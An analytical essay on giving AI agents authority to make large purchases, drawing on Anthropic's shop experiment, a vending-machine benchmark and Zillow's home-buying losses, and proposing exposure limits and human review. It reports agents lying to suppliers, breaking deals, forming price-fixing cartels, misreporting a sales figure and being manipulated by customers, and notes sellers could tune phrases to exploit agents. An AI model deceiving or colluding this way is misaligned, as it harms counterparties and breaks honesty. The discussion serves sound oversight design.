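Even without a way to pay, the agents could make promises. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius's manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, welcomed the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, about the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. The shop would pay the customer the difference if onions cost more in January, and the customer would pay the shop if they cost less.

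At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have lost $60, and at $0.50 it would have gained $60. It would have taken on this risk for free, and a customer who knew more about onions could have proposed the contract only when prices were likely to rise. Zillow took a similar risk when it offered owners its forecast resale price, but it charged a fee. The onion contract was also illegal under a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them it was illegal.

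Claudius also accepted claims without evidence, such as one employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. It later announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in. An iBuyer that accepted owners' descriptions of their basements without checking them would have the same weakness.

The testers were colleagues having fun, and they kept at it for months. Most shop customers wouldn't work so hard for a discount, so the experiment may overstate how often they would exploit the agent. But someone selling a house with a $30,000 defect has a much stronger reason to try.

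### A manager with sales targets

Anthropic had introduced a manager, Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. Seymour Cash could set goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, it praised Claudius for taking in $408.75, or 208 percent of a target, and reported that the shop had reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 quarterly goal. It gave the remaining amount as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

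After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all the revenue from a sale, so the fall in discounts alone overstated the improvement. The manager turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

As at Zillow, a company can improve the number it watches while losing money somewhere else. But unlike Zillow, which allegedly gave money away to meet a sales target, the agents weren't trying to meet one. Anthropic suspects that their training to be helpful made them behave more like a generous friend than a business.

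The agents also had trouble ending conversations. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and its manager had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence." Better instructions eventually fixed this. These exchanges did little damage in a small shop, but two agents that can sign contracts could do more overnight.

Andon Labs had seen similar generosity in its other early deployments. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent offered store credit at its discounted happy-hour price, which the company described as effectively a loan on terrible terms. As a hypothetical example, if a customer paid $80 for $100 of credit and spent it a month later, the shop would have borrowed $80 at 25 percent interest for the month.

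### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs also tests newer models in a simulation, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

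In a competitive version of the test in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street. They could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

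An invented example shows why breaking such a deal is profitable. Suppose three machines split 300 customers a day equally, and each customer buys one drink, which costs the machine $1.50 and sells for an agreed $3. Each machine earns $150 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.80 and attracts every customer, it earns $390 that day and the other two earn nothing.

Claudius lost money by trusting people. Claude Opus 5 made money, but it did so by being untrustworthy, which could be a problem for a company that sends an agent to bargain with homeowners. An agent that misled sellers, as the FTC accused Opendoor of doing, might get better results on every purchase until a regulator noticed.

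Another model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its Vending-Bench runs but still did worse than expected, according to Distill Intelligence.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the standard version of the test, almost six times Claude Opus 5's balance. The comparison is unfair to the model because its rivals were taking customers and pushing down prices, while an agent in the standard version runs the only machine. It is also unfair because the $63,000 was calculated rather than earned by a person playing through the year.

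The company has also put agents in charge of real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation among the problems. Distill Intelligence reports that an agent called Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales but lost money on one event for the sake of exposure. Such a loss is worthwhile only if the new customers come back and pay more than the goods cost.

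### Why a good shopkeeper might be a bad home buyer

An agent running a vending business gets quick feedback. If a drink sells out in a week, the agent can raise the price, and it has about 50 chances a year to learn from the result. By autumn 2021, Zillow typically needed nearly three months to resell a home, which allows about four chances a year. An agent could learn to price drinks well by trial and error and still overpay for thousands of homes before it saw what the first ones resold for.

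Mistakes are also cheaper to undo in a shop. An agent that orders too many drinks can sell them at a discount and lose a few dollars on each case. At the rate Zillow paid in 2020, reselling a $400,000 house costs about $16,700, even if the price of the house hasn't changed.

The tests also provide little information about rare disasters. If an agent makes a ruinous decision in 5 percent of simulated years, there is a 77 percent chance that five runs will contain no such year (0.95⁵). A tester would need about 300 runs without a ruinous decision to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent. Averages can hide a disaster that does occur. Four runs that end with $15,000 and one that ends $4,000 in debt have an average balance of $11,200, almost the same as Claude Opus 5's.

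None of these experiments reproduces what happened to Zillow in the summer of 2021, when price growth slowed after a record boom. An agent can deal with the simulation's dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries as they come up, but a change in the whole market affects everything it has already bought. A more relevant test would give an agent several years of rising house prices, let it buy homes that take four months to resell, and then slow the growth without telling it. The tester could count how many more homes the agent bought before it lowered its offers.

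Such a test should also vary the agent's instructions. One group of agents might have a purchase target and another only a profit goal, with the same market and starting money. If the first group kept buying longer after prices began to fall, the target would be the likely cause. Zillow's history can't show whether a target has this effect, because the company's target, forecasts and overlays all changed within a few months.

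### When many buyers use the same model

At Zillow, an error repeated across many purchases affected the homes that one company bought. If millions of people shop through agents built on a few models, a single error can affect the purchases of many unrelated buyers.

Suppose 10,000 households each use an agent to buy a $400,000 home, and each agent's valuation is typically off by 7 percent. The effect on all the households together depends on the correlation between their errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For *n* buyers with a typical error of σ, the typical error in their average valuation is:

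σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

| Correlation between errors | Typical average error | Typical total overpayment or underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | $2.8 million |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | $63 million |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | $140 million |
| 1 | 7% | $280 million |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the typical total more than 20 times as large. The households would be unlikely to notice, since each sees only its own purchase.

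The experiments don't measure this correlation, but Project Vend offers a small example. Claudius and its manager ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to accept the onion contract. A second agent therefore added less protection than a second person with different experience might have. Researchers could measure the correlation by asking agents built on different models to value the same 1,000 homes before the homes sell, then comparing the agents' errors.

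In 2021, the iBuyers' different judgments limited the damage, since Redfin was already lowering its offers when Zillow raised its own. If both had relied on the same model, they would have been more likely to make the same mistake. Different models would have helped less in 2022, when mortgage rates surprised everyone and all the remaining iBuyers lost money.

A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from an agent that uses the same model. If two agents use the same model and the same data, and both value a house at $420,000, the second estimate adds almost no information, though the buyer may take it as confirmation.

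Sellers would have more to gain from finding a weakness in an AI agent than in a human shopper, because a trick that works on one person is much harder to repeat at scale. If a phrase in a product description leads an agent to pay $10 too much, the seller can use it on every buyer with that agent, and 100,000 sales would bring in an extra $1 million. Meta is developing a standard with Shopify and Walmart for consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. A business could use its own agent to try thousands of phrases and keep whichever worked best.

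Agents could also strengthen the feedback between estimates and prices. If half of buyers used agents that paid the full Zestimate, and prices reflected the average buyer, 57.5 percent of any error in the estimate would pass into sale prices, instead of the 15 percent that Malik and Manzoor measured.

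## Setting limits on an agent's authority to make large purchases

ChatGPT Wallet and Muse have users approve each purchase. This would have done little to protect Zillow, because most of its purchases probably looked reasonable individually. The danger came from agreeing to buy about 18,000 homes when many of the prices contained the same mistake. A company that gives an agent purchase authority, the power to commit money without further approval, needs to limit the total the agent can commit as well as the amount of each purchase.

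The rules below are inferences from a few companies' losses, and most would suit a human buying team just as well.

### How much to put at risk

The company first decides how much it can afford to lose, then estimates how far off all its prices could be at once:

maximum exposure = loss budget ÷ plausible common error

If an agent has a loss budget of $100 million and could plausibly overvalue all its homes by 7 percent, it can have about $1.43 billion at risk, or some 3,570 homes at $400,000 each. In September 2021, Zillow had about five times that much in homes it owned or had agreed to buy.

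The answer depends heavily on the assumed error:

| Plausible common error | Maximum exposure | Homes at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.33 billion | 8,330 |
| 5% | $2.00 billion | 5,000 |
| 7% | $1.43 billion | 3,570 |
| 12% | $0.83 billion | 2,080 |

Zillow expected to lose up to 7 percent on its sales in late 2021. Its return fell by roughly 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters of that year. The Zestimate's median error for unlisted homes was also about 7 percent, but the match is a coincidence, because errors on individual homes mostly cancel out.

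A planned profit raises the limit. If the company expects to earn 4 percent after costs, a 7 percent error leaves a loss of 3 percent, and $100 million covers the loss on $3.33 billion of homes. This works only if nobody can spend the planned profit on higher offers later.

The 7 percent is a guess, since no price history contains the next shock, but it helps show what a growth target implies. If a home takes five months from contract to resale, a limit of 3,570 homes allows about 710 purchases a month. Zillow's target of 5,000 a month would have meant holding or being committed to 25,000 homes, worth $10 billion, and a 7 percent error would have cost $700 million. A board should approve such a target only if it is willing to accept that loss.

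The price of this rule is slower growth, and in most years the company will feel that it gave up profit for nothing.

### Counting homes the company has agreed to buy

A limit on an agent's exposure should count the homes it has contracted to buy as well as those it owns. When Zillow announced the closure of Zillow Offers, most of the further loss it forecast was on homes it had not yet bought. A limit on homes owned would not have counted them.

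The total should also include open offers that owners can accept without further approval. A company with 1,000 open offers and a usual acceptance rate of 30 percent might count 300 homes. But many more owners accept when offers are too high, so a cautious company would count 500 or 600.

When contracts are counted in full, deals that later collapse use up part of the limit. If one in ten falls through, the company is overstating its exposure on contracts by about a tenth. That seems acceptable, because owners are least likely to back out when the company has offered too much.

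The check on an AI agent's purchases has to come before the agent makes a binding promise. Anthropic's shop agent could not pay suppliers, but it was still ready to agree to a contract for onions.

### Pausing when homes stop selling

A company also needs to be able to resell what it buys. At the end of September 2021, Zillow's commitments came to nearly six quarters of sales at its pace at the time. The figures for March and June suggest how early a limit could have caught this. The contract numbers for those two months are estimates, calculated by dividing the dollar value of the contracts by $400,000 a home.

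| 2021 | Homes owned | Under contract | Sold that quarter | Quarters of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1,423 | about 1,300 | 1,965 | 1.4 |
| End of June | 3,142 | about 3,000 | 2,086 | 2.9 |
| End of September | about 9,800 | about 8,200 | 3,032 | 5.9 |

If Zillow had automatically stopped making offers when its inventory reached two quarters' worth of sales, it would have paused before the end of June. Instead, it agreed to buy about 15,000 more homes over the summer.

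The limit on an agent's purchases should be based on actual sales rather than forecasts. Zillow had expected its home-buying segment to take in about $1.45 billion in the third quarter, but it took in $1.19 billion because of renovation and resale delays. A limit based on the forecast would have been about 20 percent too high.

A good threshold is easy to pick after the fact, and this one would have given at least one false alarm. In September 2021, Opendoor owned enough homes for almost nine months of sales, before counting contracts, and it still made money on its homes over the following months. At its third-quarter pace, a one-month pause would have meant about 5,000 fewer purchases. At the $15,500 it was making on each home that winter, Opendoor would have given up about $78 million before overheads.

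This measure also makes a growing company look overstocked, because it compares current purchases with sales of homes the company bought when it was smaller. That effect is partly intended. The company can raise the limit by hiring contractors and selling homes faster, and then buy more.

A rising acceptance rate can give an earlier warning. Suppose half of owners normally accept, and the company pauses new offers in a city if the two-week rate rises by more than a quarter, to above 62.5 percent. With 200 offers, chance alone would almost never cause a rise that large. With 20 offers, chance would cause one about one time in eight, so the company should combine small cities before applying the test.

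This pause would have taken effect if the share of owners accepting Zillow's offers had risen from about 55 percent, the middle of the range executives reportedly wanted, to the 74 percent that one employee described.

The pause would have to start automatically, with someone outside the buying team deciding when to end it. A manager who is behind on purchases will usually have a plausible reason to continue. Zillow's managers could point to better software, a hot market and a rival that was buying more than twice as many homes.

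### A price ceiling that growth targets can't move

The $400,000 house from the first section shows how a ceiling would work. The company expects to keep $360,800 from the resale after selling and holding costs. Because it charges the owner a 7 percent fee, it breaks even at an offer of about $388,000, which is the ceiling. The original offer of $385,600 is below that and would be allowed. A 7 percent overlay would raise the offer to about $412,600, with an expected loss of nearly $23,000, and the system would block it.

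The ceiling has to apply to the final offer, after any changes to the price by models, analysts and add-ons. The growth team could still argue that the resale forecast was too low, but it would have to convince the person responsible for the forecast, whose pay shouldn't depend on how many homes the company buys.

Overlays can be legitimate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists them among the possible responses when a bank's model no longer performs as expected. But Zillow's overlays apparently stayed in place after the company had caught up with its target. A company could have each overlay expire after two weeks unless someone makes a new case for it, and require engineers who update the forecast to remove any overlay that corrects the same error.

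Stockbrokers have a similar problem when they raise a customer's trading limit for a day. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports that some firms had no adequate way to make sure temporary increases were reversed. It recommends written procedures for requesting, approving and reversing these increases.

The main objection to a ceiling is that a bad forecast can also make it too low. Zillow's forecasts probably were too low in early 2021, and a strict ceiling would have kept it short of its purchase target for longer. But a company with too low a ceiling misses some profit on homes it doesn't buy, while one that offers too much attracts more sellers and loses money on every home it buys from them.

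### Recording who changed the price

Former employees and executives still disagree about whether people or software set Zillow's high prices. A simple log could have settled the question by recording the model's price for each home and every later change, along with the person or program that made the change, the reason for it, and its expiry date.

Suppose a model prices a house at $400,000. An analyst takes off $8,000 because the living room is dark, and a growth program adds $28,000. The company pays $420,000 and resells the house for $394,000. Measured against the resale price, the model was $6,000 too high, the analyst's figure of $392,000 was $2,000 too low, and the final offer was $26,000 too high. The company would need to compare prices this way for a few hundred houses to see whose changes helped.

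The log should include price reductions as well as increases. An analyst who cuts every price will seldom buy a bad house but will lose many good ones without anyone noticing. When an owner declines a reduced offer and sells to someone else, the company can often look up the sale price in public records and check whether the cut was justified.

Logging costs little per home. The company's lawyers may be wary of it, because shareholders could sue and use the log to show that managers raised offers against advice. A log would be equally useful in defending a company whose managers had sincerely believed the forecasts.

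People who must give a reason for overriding a warning can also write "market conditions" every time. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order that triggered a warning, and that a supervisor separately review those reasons.

### Widening authority after the resales come in

Bank regulators use the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's output with actual results. For a home-buying agent, this means saving the forecast for each home at the time of the offer, then comparing it with the resale price. As the example of 100 homes showed, including later sales of homes whose owners rejected the agent's offer can make its forecasts look accurate even when it overpaid for the homes it bought.

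The agent might begin with a limit of 500 homes, which doubles each time 90 percent of a test group has resold and the errors are acceptably small. Waiting for 90 percent matters because the better homes tend to sell first. If each round takes eight months, the limit reaches 4,000 homes after two years.

A test for expanding an agent's purchasing authority should count forecast errors in both directions, not just check that resales make a profit. Zillow's returns were far above its guardrail in the first half of 2021, so under a profit test it would have gained authority to buy more just before its losses. But missing the guardrail by that much, even in the profitable direction, was evidence that Zillow couldn't forecast prices well. A test that counted both kinds of error would have left its authority unchanged.

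Two years is a long time to wait if a rival is growing faster. Even 4,000 good resales are weak evidence of what happens when prices fall, if they all came from a rising market. A good record can therefore justify more trust in how the agent prices kitchens and neighborhoods, but the company shouldn't use it to lower the pricing error it assumes all its homes share when it sets its exposure limit.

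A company may replace an AI agent's underlying model before the homes bought by the old model have resold, so the agent's past record no longer describes the model spending the money. The company can have the new model price homes for several months without buying any, while the old one continues to make purchases, and then compare both models' forecasts with the same resales. This trial can't show how owners would respond to the new model's offers, so the new model should start with a smaller limit.

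A company should lower an agent's purchasing limit much faster than it raises it. If the company has to list homes for less than it paid, it can cut the limit that week instead of waiting for the homes to sell.

### Giving reviewers the power to hold a purchase

Zillow's analysts could object to the add-ons but couldn't stop them. Their objections fell short of the "effective challenge" that the regulators recommend in their guidance, meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organization to get things changed.

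A reviewer with real power would see the final offer and could hold it for, say, two days. Only someone outside the buying team could overrule the hold, and they would have to give a reason in writing. Reviewing every home this way would eliminate the speed that an iBuyer's customers pay for, but reviewing one in ten is manageable. At 5,000 contracts a month and two hours per review, checking one in ten would take six or seven full-time reviewers. Zillow had more than 100 pricing analysts.

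The company then has to choose which homes to check. Orchard, a home-finance startup, relied on its automated system for about 70 percent of the process and brought in people for the rest, including when there were too few comparable sales, The Real Deal reported. This is sensible for unusual houses, but it would not catch a model that gives wrong prices with high confidence scores across the whole market, so some of the checks should be random.

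The harder objection is that the reviewers may be worse than the model.

### When people improve on an algorithm

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that 90 percent of judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

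These results are hard to obtain in court, because a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come back for trial. A home buyer can get them more easily, since many of the homes it turns down sell publicly within months. It could use those sales to find out which of its reviewers belong to the 10 percent.

Whether review is worth paying for can depend on how good the reviewers are. Suppose an agent wants to buy 100 homes. Twenty have a hidden defect and would lose $30,000 each, and the other 80 would earn $8,000 each. Reviewing all of them costs $50,000.

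| | Skilled reviewer | Reviewer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bad homes stopped | 12 | 4 |
| Good homes stopped | 8 | 16 |
| Losses avoided | $360,000 | $120,000 |
| Profit given up | $64,000 | $128,000 |
| Net gain after the cost of review | $246,000 | −$58,000 |

Both reviewers stop 20 homes, so a manager who only counted holds couldn't tell them apart.

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did best on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. The experiments all predate today's models, and there should be fewer such tasks as AI improves. Pricing a house may remain one for a while, but only if the reviewer has information the model lacks,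 for example from visiting the house.

Results from medical diagnosis are more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI systems on their own, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

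This explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a model and a reviewer are each typically off by 7 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their two estimates is off by about 5 percent. If the reviewer starts from the model's number and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average is off by 6.6 percent, an improvement that hardly justifies the reviewer's salary.

Reviewers tend to follow software recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice might get more blame if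 the release goes badly. An analyst who holds a purchase while the company is behind on its target would be in a similar position.

A company can reduce this effect by having reviewers write down their own price before they see the model's. It should also judge reviewers on resale results rather than on how many purchases they approve.

Human control can also change prices for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over it. Algorithms that encourage collusion when every firm uses them could make prices more competitive when only some firms used them and people stayed in control. The experiment studied how competing firms set prices, so it doesn't show that people would make better offers for houses.

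People have drawn two opposite lessons from Zillow, and I don't think either one follows.

Trusting the model and keeping managers from overriding it may not prevent large losses. If former employees are right, Zillow would have come close to breaking even in late 2021 without managers' adjustments to the model's output. But the same model had failed to predict the boom that spring, and nobody outside Zillow knows how well it would have forecast the slowdown on its own. A year later, Opendoor, which had boasted of how little its staff intervened, lost about $28,000 a home.

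Another safeguard is to keep people involved in purchasing decisions. Zillow had many people involved, including the executives who set the purchase target. RedfinNow had specialists review every offer, but it also lost money in 2022. Reviewers can catch mistakes about a particular house, but a company still needs an exposure limit in case it misjudges the whole market.

### Which existing rules would apply

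US regulators have already written versions of several of these rules for banks, mortgage lenders and stockbrokers.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the model-risk guidance quoted above, replacing guidance from 2011. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Besides outcomes analysis and effective challenge, it recommends assessing the combined risk of models that share the same data or assumptions. If a bank urgently needs a model before finishing its checks, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

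But the guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. Its definition of a model leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so it might not cover a flat 7 percent added to every offer, even though that increase could do more damage than the software that calculates the offers.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, covered agents in a separate framework for its examiners on November 4. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. It ties the strength of controls to the harm an agent could do, so a simple agent that can start transactions may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. By that standard, Zillow's overlay program would have deserved more attention than the neural network behind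 the Zestimate.

The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who monitors the system and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank might choose between these two kinds of oversight partly by how easily it can reverse the action. A house purchase is expensive to reverse, which favors approval beforehand. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

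In 2024, six federal agencies adopted a binding rule on automated valuation models in mortgage lending, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024) requires lenders, and companies that package mortgages into securities, to have controls that support confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data and conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with nondiscrimination law. Each institution designs its own controls.

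Some commenters asked the agencies to cover valuations of people's homes for any purpose, but the agencies limited the rule to decisions about mortgages and mortgage securities. If the same software valued a house for an iBuyer's offer and later for the next owner's mortgage, only the mortgage valuation would have to meet the standards.

The closest match to an exposure limit comes from the stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject any order that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must manage these financial controls itself, review them every year, and have its chief executive certify them.

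A company can set a limit that has no effect. FINRA has found firms whose thresholds were unreasonable for their business, and others that relied on several separate controls without adding up the total. An iBuyer could make the second mistake by giving each of 25 cities its own limit and never checking the total.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Binding? | Does it reach an AI agent buying for a company? |
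|---|---|---|---|
| Model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | No, it excludes AI agents |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Examiners of banks the OCC supervises | No | Only if the company is one of those banks |
| Valuation-model rule | Mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage securities | Yes | Only if it values a home for a mortgage decision |
| Market access rule | Brokers and dealers with access to exchanges | Yes | Indirectly, if the agent trades securities through a broker |

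None of the four would limit how many houses Opendoor or a similar company could let an agent buy. Other laws still apply to them. The FTC acted against Opendoor over what it told sellers, and shareholders sued Zillow over what it told investors, but neither case was about how much a company could spend.

A company could copy the market access rule's design without waiting for a regulator. The software that issues binding offers would keep the running total, and the agent could not edit it. With a limit of 3,570 homes and 3,500 already committed, the software would allow 70 more and refuse the next one, regardless of the reasons the agent gave for buying it.
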